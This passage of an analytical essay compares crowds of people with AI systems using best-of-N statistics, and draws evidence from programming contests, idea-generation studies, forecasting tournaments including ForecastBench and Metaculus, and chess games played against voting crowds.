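Consistency matters much less when the luck is Gumbel-distributed. A perfectly steady AI would need a lead of 20.9 SDs for a 99% chance of beating the best of eight billion people, compared with 21.4 for an AI that varied as much as they did. The difference is small because the best of N Gumbel-distributed attempts varies as much as a single attempt, however large N is. Most of the AI's risk of losing therefore comes from an exceptionally good human attempt, and only a larger lead reduces that risk. Both the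 lead an AI needs and the benefit it gets from consistency depend on the shape of the human tail, which is uncertain.

### Whether enough weak agents can match any strong one

The exchange rate seems to imply that enough attempts can always make up for lower ability, because N can always be made larger than A. Joe Carlsmith considered a more general argument of this kind in *How might we solve the alignment problem*, when he asked whether many copies of a weaker, trusted AI could do the work of a stronger one.

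If enough agents with an IQ of 100, given enough time, can do anything that one agent with an IQ of 101 can do, and the same holds for each further point of IQ, then it seems to follow that enough agents with an IQ of 100 can do anything that an agent with an IQ of 1000 can do. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to accept that at some level a one-point increase in IQ makes something possible that no number of slightly weaker agents could ever achieve.

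Carlsmith was not convinced, because the same reasoning seems to imply that enough mice could invent general relativity. He excluded trivial routes to success, such as mice flailing around until they hit on the theory by chance.

A reader of the essay replied with a comparison to weightlifting. Enough four-year-olds can lift anything a five-year-old can, enough five-year-olds can lift anything a six-year-old can, and this may hold all the way up to the world champion. But no crowd of four-year-olds can lift the champion's weight, because only a few can get their hands on it at once.

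Another reader pointed out a gap in the argument, which compares a group at one level with a single agent at the next. But to get from 100 to 102, agents with an IQ of 100 must replace a whole group of agents with an IQ of 101. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that enough agents at each level can do anything that any number of agents at the next level can do.

When the task is to produce the best single attempt and the luck is Gumbel-distributed, this stronger premise is true. If one agent at the higher level matches A agents at the lower level, then 100 agents at the higher level match 100 × A at the lower. The argument works, but the number of agents multiplies at every step. Suppose it takes 105 agents at one level to match 100 at the next. Matching one agent with an IQ of 1000 would then take 900 steps and about 12 billion billion agents with an IQ of 100, more than a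 billion times the world's population. Eight billion would be enough only if each step required at most about 2.6% more agents.

With a bell curve the conclusion still holds, but the larger the group that improves, the more ordinary people it takes to match each member's improvement. On average, the best of four ordinary attempts equals one attempt by an agent that always scores one SD above the ordinary average. If eight billion people all improved by one SD, matching their best attempt would take more than 1,000 ordinary people for each improved person. Carlsmith similarly points out that even if enough people could in principle do a job, there may be too few people or too little time in practice.

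The argument fails if the weaker agents can never score above some level. F equals 1 at that level, so F^N is also 1 however large N is. A stronger agent that always scores above that level therefore beats any number of them.

A ceiling can exist even if ability never jumps sharply from one level to the next. Suppose that agents at level 100 produce attempts spread evenly between 100 and 110 points, those at level 101 between 101 and 111, and so on. Enough agents at level 100 will almost certainly produce an attempt very close to 110. That beats one attempt from level 101 nine times in ten, one from level 105 half the time, and one from level 110 never. The weaker group's chance of winning falls by about ten percentage points with each level, so it reaches zero after ten levels. If "can match" means "usually beats", enough agents at any level can match one agent at the next level, but it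 doesn't follow that enough agents at level 100 can match one agent at every higher level.

The dispute therefore depends on whether weaker agents face a ceiling on the task. The bell curve and the Gumbel distribution have no upper limit, but that is a mathematical convenience. They give even a mouse a minute chance of producing general relativity, and Carlsmith excluded lucky successes of that kind.

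Readers of the essay suggested several sources of real ceilings. One argued that one person has to have two parts of a problem in mind to notice a connection between them, which limits how finely a group can divide a hard problem. Another argued that no amount of time helps someone learn a subject that takes more memory than they have. Carlsmith credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with a third possibility, a threshold below which an agent makes errors faster than it can find and remove them. Agents just above the threshold could still do the work, but only very slowly, because they would spend most of their time checking for errors.

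One reader quoted the researcher Carl Shulman as saying that scientific output falls steeply as ability declines, but that there is no point where less able scientists suddenly achieve nothing. He argued that without Einstein, others would have discovered general relativity later, once they had more data. This supports the view that many good physicists can replace one great physicist if they have enough time. It is weak evidence about a much larger gap in ability, since the best and the average physicist have similar brains and memories.

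Chess offers a test with a larger crowd. *New report*, a summary of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites Garry Kasparov's victory over "The World" as evidence that adding people is an inefficient way to increase human problem-solving power. But The World chose its moves by vote, as did the crowd that drew with Magnus Carlsen. A closer test of whether numbers can replace ability would have the crowd play the best move any member found, though someone would have to recognise that move.

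## Open innovation contests: what extra entrants add

Extra entrants add attempts, one of which may be the best (the parallel-path effect), but they can also discourage everyone else from trying hard (the incentive effect). Terwiesch and Xu modeled both effects together, and *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) later measured them in thousands of real programming contests.

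Economists had mostly advised organisers to limit entry, and in some of their models the ideal number of competitors was two. But organisers have often let anyone enter. In 1418 the office in charge of building Florence's cathedral invited anyone to submit ideas for its dome. It received more than a dozen proposals and, after more than a year, chose one from Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker.

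### Rooms of 15 to 20 programmers

The contests took place on TopCoder, a platform where programmers from around the world compete to write software. In its regular algorithm contests, competitors have 75 minutes to solve three problems. The points available for a problem start to fall when a competitor opens it, and a program that fails the automated tests scores nothing.

Several hundred people usually enter a TopCoder contest at once. TopCoder splits them into virtual rooms of at most 20, gives every room in a division the same problems, and ranks people within their room. Competitors can see who else is in their room, their TopCoder ratings, and who has already submitted a solution.

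This arrangement produces many small contests on the same problem. Boudreau and colleagues analysed 9,661 of them, covering 645 problems set between 2001 and 2007, all from the division for higher-rated programmers. In 99% of these contests, the room held between 15 and 20 people. The exact number was close to random, because entrants rarely divided evenly into twenties and some who signed up never appeared. Those who stayed away did not yet know the problems or their rivals. The researchers compared rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusted for the participants' skill ratings.

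In the preferred estimate, each extra competitor lowered a room's average score by 4.63 points, compared with a typical average of 283. The drop was about as large in contests that offered no prize money. Rankings are public and employers look at them, so members had other reasons to care about winning. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so "effort" here means concentration rather than hours of work.

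The top score in the room fell by only 0.88 points per extra competitor, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra attempt seems to have made up for most of the lost effort. The 90th percentile score fell by 9.4 points, while the median fell by 1.7. Boudreau and colleagues leave the reason for this difference open. Leading competitors may be more easily discouraged, or the weaker scores may have been unable to fall far because the scale stops at zero.

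### Problems with no standard method

TopCoder's staff sort problems into 16 fields of knowledge, such as geometry, graph theory and sorting, and about half of the problems draw on more than one. Single-field problems usually have a standard solution method. Competitors don't see the classification, so they have to work out what kind of problem they face. Extra competitors had opposite effects on the top score for single-field and multi-field problems.

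| Problems | Change in average score per extra competitor | Change in top score per extra competitor |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| From one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| From several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Going from 15 competitors to 20 would therefore lower the top score by about 27 points on a single-field problem and raise it by about 11 on a multi-field one. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant. The multi-field gain of 2.2 points per added competitor is less certain, because it is the sum of two estimates with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1 points.

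Two of the problems suggest why the effect reverses. In one, contestants had to calculate how many playing cards it takes to build an overlapping bridge out from the edge of a table, which requires only a well-known mathematical series. Of the 264 submissions, 82% were correct, so practically every room would have had a correct solution with or without five more people, and the top score depended on how fast the quickest person worked.

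The other problem concerned tactics in three-a-side basketball and combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a working program. If each person had the same independent chance of success, a group of 15 would produce at least one working program 89% of the time, and a group of 20 about 95% of the time. One competitor wrote afterwards that almost everyone who solved the problem did so differently.

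Boudreau and colleagues also checked whether multi-field problems make the winner harder to predict. Scores varied more on these problems. The chance that the highest-rated person in the room would win fell by 7% with each additional field, but the drop was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that extra entrants are more useful when nobody knows the right approach, but only weak evidence that the favourite is more likely to lose.

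### From 20 entrants to millions

The results show that even experienced competitors do slightly worse when they face a few more rivals, but we can't tell from this how much worse people would do against a million. If the average score kept falling by 4.6 points for each added person, it would reach zero with about 80 people in a room, which is implausible. Boudreau and colleagues found a similar slope when they added special contests with rooms of fewer than 15 and more than 20 people, but even these rooms held far fewer people than a large crowd.

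The same applies to the parallel-path effect. On a bell curve, going from 15 to 20 people raises the expected best attempt by only 0.13 SD, while going from 20 to eight billion would raise it by more than 4.5 SDs. TopCoder's scores also have a ceiling, since nobody can do better than submit a correct program immediately. Fifty people with the same chance of success would almost certainly have solved the basketball problem. Finding a better solution than anyone has imagined is a different task, and Boudreau and colleagues expect many real innovation problems to be more uncertain than TopCoder's.

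In 2006 Netflix offered the $1 million Netflix Prize for software that would improve its film recommendations by 10%, and 5,169 individuals and teams sent in entries. The 2009 winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, was a merger of three formerly competing teams, and its entry blended the predictions of hundreds of models.

The formulas for the best of N leave out this kind of success because they treat the other entrants only as rivals, whereas here the rivals also supplied parts of the winning entry. Merging entries was unusually easy, since anyone can average two predicted film ratings, and Netflix could automatically score the result against ratings it had withheld. Two designs for a cathedral dome are harder to combine. Still, an AI that entered an open contest of this kind might have to beat a combination of the best human entries.

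### How a limit on tries changes the value of numbers

*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) explains when a larger field produces more attempts and when it only divides the same number of attempts among more people. In its model, each entrant looks for ideas one at a time, at the same cost per idea, and after each one either submits it or keeps looking. Whoever submits the best idea wins a fixed prize.

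With no limit on the number of tries, each entrant keeps trying until it finds an idea in the top fraction Nc/W of all possible ideas, where N is the number of entrants, c the cost of an idea and W the prize. Suppose the prize is 1,000 times the cost of an idea. With two entrants, each stops at an idea in the top 0.2%, after examining 500 ideas on average. With a hundred entrants, each stops at one in the top 10%, after examining ten on average. The expected total across all entrants is 1,000 ideas in both cases.

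A contest with a hundred entrants even produces a slightly worse winning idea than a contest with two. A new idea would beat the winner about once in 1,500 tries with two entrants, and once in 1,010 with a hundred. This is because each entrant in a field of two keeps searching until they find an exceptional idea, while entrants in a field of a hundred stop once they have a good one. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that two entrants is the best number for the organiser in this case, whatever the distribution of ideas.

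A deadline can reverse this result. Suppose each entrant has time for at most two ideas and may submit the better one, and the prize is worth 100 ideas. Solving the model's equation for several field sizes gives these figures:

| Entrants | Entrants stop at their first idea if it is in the top | Expected total number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 4% | 20 |
| 50 | 5% | 97 |
| 90 | 89% | 100 |

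Up to about 50 entrants, almost everyone uses both tries, so the number of attempts grows nearly in proportion to the number of entrants. At first, people become choosier as rivals join, because a merely good idea is less likely to win. Beyond about 50 entrants, the prize can't cover the cost of more attempts, and each newcomer mostly replaces somebody else's second try. An influential model from 1995 implied that entrants become less choosy with every new rival, which Ozdenoren and Erkurt attribute to a missing term in the derivation. They say another group independently found the missing term in 2026.

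If exceptional ideas are also far better than ordinary ones, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, then under a time limit the organiser does better with more entrants. Having many human entrants should therefore help most when time is short and the value of ideas varies enormously. The model assumes that entrants only want the prize, but TopCoder's members evidently had other motives too.

### The best AI ideas against the best human ideas

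Several studies have directly compared ideas from people and AI systems. An early one, *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-4's ideas with those of students at an elite American university. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller version of that study.

The human ideas came from a 2021 course in which 50 MBA students proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers chose 200 of their several hundred ideas at random. GPT-4 produced another 200, half of them after seeing six ideas that had scored well in earlier years. College-age Americans recruited online then rated how likely they would be to buy the products, with about 20 people rating each one.

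The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's, and 49.3% for those it produced after seeing good examples. Only five of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from students. Rewording the students' ideas in GPT-4's style barely changed their ratings, so better writing doesn't seem to explain the gap.

If ratings of both sets of ideas follow bell curves of similar width, these shares imply that GPT-4's average rating was about one standard deviation higher. Students would then have needed six or seven thousand ideas, instead of 200, to match the best of GPT-4's 200. This is probably an overestimate, because GPT-4's ideas resembled one another more than the students' did. The students' ideas were also far from the best available, since they were randomly selected from one class.

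Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, found a larger gap with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. Groups of three or six AI agents and 114 human teams of the same sizes discussed problems such as plastic waste and employee turnover. Five people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. The product of the two ratings averaged 0.297 for the AI teams and 0.151 for the human teams.

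The best AI idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48. The AI had more chances at a high score, with 4,541 ideas to the humans' 341, but it would probably still have won with equal numbers. About 5% of the AI ideas scored above 0.47, so a random 341 of them would have included around 15 that beat the best human idea. Slightly more than 5% of the human ideas beat the average AI idea.

In a word-list test of original thinking by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 28% of people beat GPT-4's best average score. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) asked 14 models to find unusual uses for everyday objects. Every model beat the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human ones. A human answer was about 36 times as likely as a model's to be that good.

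If models' scores vary less than people's, that would explain how models can win on average and still rarely produce the best answer. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) compared leading models with American adults, including professional actors, on a test that asks for associations with a given word. Human scores ranged from 0.346 to 0.850, and model scores from 0.689 to 0.825. However, Haase and colleagues found that one model given the same prompt could produce anything from below-average to original answers, so consistency is not the whole explanation.

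Making models larger may not be enough to close the gap. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the word-list test to 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and compared their scores with those of 26,585 people. Larger models scored higher, but each further increase in size added less. It is doubtful how much these results apply to useful ideas. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) questions whether the test is a valid measure of models' creativity, since in people it mainly captures novelty.

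Human results also depend on how hard people try. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, a 2025 replication of the study by Koivisto and Grassini, ran the unusual-uses task in its original form and again with better instructions and more time. The AI systems had the higher average both times, but their best ideas were significantly better than people's only in the original form, because people's best ideas improved with the better instructions and extra time. Volunteers in a short online test may therefore be a poor guide to what people can do when the result matters to them.

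These findings partly conflict. GPT-4's product ideas were less novel than the students' but more appealing to buyers, which suggests that the models' lead depends on what the judges reward. Yet the AI teams in the study by Hu and colleagues scored higher than people on novelty and only matched them on usefulness. Newer models, discussion between agents, or less motivated human teams could each explain the difference.

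### Whether raters can recognise the best idea

On TopCoder, automated tests identify the best program within minutes. Nobody can test a product idea that way, so its score depends partly on who happens to rate it. In the rewording experiment by Terwiesch and colleagues, different people rated the original and reworded versions of each student idea. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.53, which gives a rough measure of this effect.

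If rewording the ideas didn't change their substance, one panel's ratings would correlate at about 0.73 (the square root of 0.53) with those of an unlimited panel. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 200 would be about 2.7 standard deviations above average, but the one the panel rated highest would average only 2.0. A perfect judge would do as well choosing from fewer than 30 ideas. With four times as many raters, about 80 per idea, the panel choosing from 200 ideas would do as well as a perfect judge choosing from nearly 100.

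The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because rewording must have changed some ideas a little and lowered the correlation. But more raters help only with disagreements between individuals. If most buyers fail to see the value of an unfamiliar product, a larger panel will reject it with more confidence. Terwiesch and colleagues cite earlier research that found that average purchase intent is the best available indicator of an idea's future value, but it still doesn't establish which product will succeed.

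Noisy ratings also exaggerate the top scores, since the highest-rated idea is often one that its raters happened to like unusually well. The effect is larger for the side with more entries. The best AI idea's score of 0.77 in Hu and colleagues' study is probably partly luck, because it came from five raters and was the highest of 4,541 scores.

With a very large human crowd, judging the ideas could take more work than coming up with them. Each rater in the product study judged about 40 ideas, and each idea needed about 20 raters. At that rate, a million ideas would require half a million raters. A quick first round could reduce the number of ideas, but it might eliminate an unusual one that only a few people appreciate.

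## Forecasting tournaments and voting crowds: choosing among many attempts

The formulas for the best of N assume that somebody can find the best attempt and use it. For some tasks this is easy because success can be checked directly, for example by running a program's tests or trying a key in a lock. A crowd working on such a task can fail thousands of times and still benefit from a single success, because everyone will recognise it.

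Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known. In January 2022, one person might have put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 90% and another at 10%. Within weeks it was clear whose forecast was better, but anyone deciding whether to leave Kyiv needed to know sooner. Someone who can't tell good attempts from bad ones can only pick at random and should expect an average score, which in the opening example is 50 points instead of 88 or 89.

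A person with many attempts to choose from can select the answer of whoever has done best before, or aggregate everyone's answers into one. Forecasting tournaments show how well each approach works, because organisers can score every forecast once the outcomes are known.

### The winner's luck

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) used simulations to show that the winner of a large forecasting tournament is often not among the most skilled entrants, even though the scoring rule favours skill. Contestants in the model give a probability q for each of 100 events. They score (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The lowest total wins.

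If the true probability of the event is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the event's unpredictability and is the same for everyone. The second is a penalty for inaccuracy, and it is zero only for someone who gives the true probability.

The true probabilities in the simulation ran from 5% to 95%. Each contestant had a typical error. For example, a contestant with an error of 0.1 gave forecasts that were 0.1 too high or too low, at random. Someone who always gave the true probability would average 16.75 points. An error of 0.1 adds about one point to that, and an error of 0.3 adds about seven.

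As expected, the more accurate forecaster usually won in one-to-one comparisons. A perfect forecaster beat one with an error of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments, and a forecaster with an error of 0.1 beat one with an error of 0.2 in 92%. Aldous then simulated a tournament with 300 contestants, whose errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

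To see why, suppose all 100 events are as uncertain as a coin toss. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% for each event averages a slightly worse 26, but their score has an SD of about one point, so they have roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Against 100 such people, the perfect forecaster would win fewer than one in a million tournaments.

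Small errors do little harm in this scoring system. An error of 0.1 worsens the score by only 0.01 points per question on average, but it moves the score on each question by about 0.1 in one direction or the other. A forecast of 60% for an even chance improves the score half the time, whereas a mistake in most sports nearly always hurts. The most accurate contestants also give almost identical forecasts, so together they amount to little more than one attempt. The forecasts of slightly less accurate contestants scatter around the truth, and a few of these contestants score well by luck.

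The paradox weakened when Aldous made everyone less accurate. With errors from 0.15 to 0.45, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, though the very best won less often than one might expect. Aldous also warns that the model treats people's errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so there are fewer distinct attempts that could win by luck. The best forecasters can still win real tournaments.

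Still, the model describes a task on which no AI could reliably beat the best of many people. An AI that knew every true probability would be the favourite against any one person but might almost never come first in a large field. However, the people who beat it wouldn't help anyone who had to act on a forecast, because nobody could have identified them beforehand.

### A contest with 508 forecasters

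Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran a contest of about this size with two amateur statisticians, Sam Marks and Eric Neyman. In January 2022, 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine. *Who Predicted 2022* (Alexander, 2023) reports the results.

The organisers used a logarithmic score, which is higher the less probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% to every question would have scored 40.21. The winner scored 25.68, roughly the same as giving 64% to the correct answer every time.

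| Forecaster or method | Percentile among the 508 entrants |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 11th |
| Average of all 508 entrants | 84th |
| Median superforecaster | 84th |
| Average of the 12 superforecasters | 97th |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th |

Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price serves as a probability. The markets beat 506 of the 508 entrants.

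Anyone could have used every method in the table in January 2022, since the superforecasters already had that title and the market prices were public. But no one could identify the two individuals who beat the markets until a year later. Alexander notes that 508 entries gave 508 chances to beat the markets by coincidence, though he thinks the winner must also have had extraordinary skill.

The winner, a data scientist at Amazon, gave a similar account. He had tried to maximise his chance of coming first instead of the accuracy of each answer. He thought people were underrating the chance that Russia would invade, and that an invasion would also upset inflation and asset prices, so he raised his forecasts on all those questions together. He said he would probably have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded. The eighth-placed entrant had told the organisers that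 he was being deliberately overconfident because only winning mattered. A contest that rewards only first place encourages entrants to gamble, which makes its winner a less trustworthy adviser.

The entries were not fully independent either. Alexander entered first, everyone else could see his answers, and anyone who skipped a question received his answer by default. One prizewinner said he had skipped many questions and relied on the given predictions when in doubt.

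Market participants had more time for research than contestants, who could spend at most five minutes on each question, but this may not explain much of the markets' lead. In the following year's contest, which Alexander describes in *Who Predicted 2023?*, one group had the same limit while another had unlimited time and could look at other people's guesses. Their median scores were nearly identical. Marks and Neyman thought it more likely that the markets did better because people bet only on questions they know something about, while the contest encouraged everyone to answer every question. Most of the 2022 markets had fewer than ten participants.

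### Why averaging beats picking last year's winner

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. With Aldous's scoring rule, the gain is exact:

score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people give probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. They score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts. The average forecast therefore never scores worse than a randomly chosen person would on average, and its advantage grows as their forecasts spread further apart. The person who said 90% scored better still, but would have scored worst if the event had not happened.

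Last year's winner should beat a randomly chosen entrant too, because winning takes some skill. But part of a winning score is luck, which doesn't carry over to the next year. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 508 entrants is about three standard deviations above average. The superforecasters' average, at the 97th percentile, was about 1.9 above. To match it the next year, the winner would have to keep more than 60% of his lead over the average entrant.

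Few top forecasters seem to stay that far ahead. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, has about 50 questions and is open to both people and AI systems. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander compared the spring results with the standings partway through the summer. Two people and two AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. The AI that came third in spring was 40th.

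Past accuracy does predict future accuracy to some extent. Aldous quotes a study of earlier tournaments in which superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two years running, and in the 2022 contest the median superforecaster outscored 84% of the other participants. But these earlier results identified a group of good forecasters, and picking a single champion from the same data is much harder. Choosing a group and averaging its forecasts combines the benefits of selection and aggregation. For the 12 superforecasters, averaging raised the result from the 84th percentile to the 97th.

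Selection helps less when forecasters differ little in skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined a large tournament on threats to human survival. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 SD apart, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change.

Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. An average of such forecasts would have been just as wrong. A dissenter who gave 60% would have been closer, but that forecast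 would have helped only if people had known to trust it.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about level with superforecasters and well ahead of the public. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. The test's index gives 100 to a forecaster who is always certain and always right, and 50 to one who always says 50%. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reported the scores from autumn 2026. The last column converts these scores to squared error, where lower is better.

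| Forecaster | ForecastBench index | Approximate squared error per question |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | over 61 | 0.15 |

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a squared error of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would match them in late 2026. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. This is hard to reconcile with Harford's figures, in which models without special tuning still score slightly below ordinary people, so AI's lead over the public is clearest for specialised systems.

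These systems usually run a language model through a long research process. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that had reached the same level. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first to rank above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, so they depend more on judgement than on looking up data.

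Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but concedes that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. The human record is also small. Half of the superforecasters' overall score is based on 57 market questions, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's data.

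Another objection, raised by a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that, given enough evaluations, an AI system would eventually pass the human mark by luck. New systems enter ForecastBench every two weeks. This would be a good reason to doubt a single leading entry, but it is less convincing when systems from several developers reach the same level and many rank above the superforecasters, as 17 entries did in July's preliminary results on questions drawn from statistical data.

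Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question against professionals | Statistically significant? |
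|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

In the summer of 2026, the best individual people were still ahead of the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat all 274 bots, but professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The results also show the value of choosing bots before averaging their forecasts, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Choosing the single best bot is much harder, because the leading bots' scores are close together relative to their uncertainty. *FutureEval spring results* reports average scores from 13.2 to 18.9 for the leading bots, with uncertainty intervals typically about 8.5 points wide.

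In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer Cup with 661 points to the best person's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, likened such results to exhibition matches and did not take them as proof that AI had caught up. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind, partly because an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

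The evidence on whether AI can beat markets is mixed. *The copier line* found that, as of August 2026, no ForecastBench entry had demonstrably beaten the market price. Harford notes that AI systems are neither better nor worse than the market at forecasting interest rate decisions. Yet one founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Luck is one possible explanation, since we rarely hear from people whose bots lost money. Another is that, as Alexander points out, an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for badly priced bets, which takes speed more than better judgement of any one question.

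It is unclear how much further AI can pull ahead. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because human performance is already close to the limit set by chance. In terms of Aldous's formula, they think nearly all of a good forecaster's score comes from p(1 − p), which ability cannot reduce. Alexander disagrees with them on most things but has found no decisive answer to this argument, and expects to know within the next year or two whether they are right.

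Most of these tests also use simple questions about what will happen, but decision-makers usually want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried such conditional questions in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them. In November 2026, the experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

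### Chess against the world

A crowd playing a game together has to settle on a single move each turn, before anyone knows how the game will end. Three of the strongest players in history have played against large online crowds that chose their moves by vote.

| Year | Opponent | Size of the crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | more than 50,000 | Kasparov won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | about 70,000 | Anand won |
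| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | about 143,000 | draw |

Voting protects a crowd from individual blunders. If 101 people choose between two moves and each has an independent 60% chance of picking the better one, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Players who have learned the same rules of thumb will often misjudge the same position, and a larger crowd doesn't help then. Carlsen's opponents nearly blundered this way on move five.

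When voters discuss their options, a good idea can win the vote even if only a few people thought of it. In the 1999 game, the 15-year-old American player Irina Krush suggested the crowd's tenth move, which was new. She was one of four young experts the organisers appointed to recommend moves, and she worked closely with the players on the game's online forum. Chess suits this kind of persuasion better than forecasting does, because a player who thinks a move is bad can often show the reply that refutes it.

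The coaches also narrowed the choice to a few sensible moves for most voters, which makes it hard to say how much of the crowd's strength came from its size. Four or five experts with a forum full of helpers might have played about as well without the other 140,000 people.

Slow play made this possible, because the crowds that faced Kasparov and Carlsen had about a day for each move. That was long enough for people to divide up the possible continuations, check one another's analysis and read the coaches' advice. Kasparov's opponents could also consult chess computers. Extra time helps a single player too, but one person cannot examine dozens of continuations at once. The process broke down on move 58 against Kasparov, when Krush's recommendation reached the website late. Most voters had to decide without it, and the crowd narrowly chose a different move, though it is unclear whether hers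 would have saved the game.

Three games cannot show whether larger crowds do better. The coaches and voters were different each time, and Carlsen's game used freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless.

These games also don't test the best of N, because a brilliant move that only a few people saw would lose the vote unless they persuaded many of the others. Such a test would require a judge stronger than anyone in the crowd to pick the best suggestion on every move. A modern chess program could do that, but it could also play the game itself.

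Another test would be to let everyone play their own game against Carlsen and count only the best result. Under the standard chess rating formula, a strong club player rated 2,000 can expect to score about 0.8% against an opponent rated 2,840, roughly Carlsen's level, with a draw counting as half a win. A thousand such players would expect about eight points in total, so at least one would almost certainly draw or win. The formula may be unreliable for such a large rating gap, but the calculation suggests that someone in a crowd of 143,000 would probably do at least as well as the crowd did by voting. However, a team that had to choose one player for a single game would have no way of knowing which one to send.

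## AI systems against the best human competitors and against long-open problems

Organisers of world finals in competitive programming choose a small number of finalists by their earlier results. The finalists all work on the same problems at the same time, and a computer scores their entries, so taste plays no part in who wins. An AI that beats every finalist has therefore beaten something close to the best of a very large field.

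How well a final represents the whole field depends on how much luck affects the results. Qualifying rounds pick out the most able people, but the best attempt may still come from someone who didn't qualify. Suppose luck follows a Gumbel distribution and 12 people out of 1,000 reach the final. If each finalist is as likely to produce the best attempt as 20 ordinary competitors combined, it would come from a finalist about one time in five, rising to about five times in six if each is as likely as 400. Few people solve a very hard programming problem by luck, so a programming final probably represents its field well.

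### Two AtCoder finals

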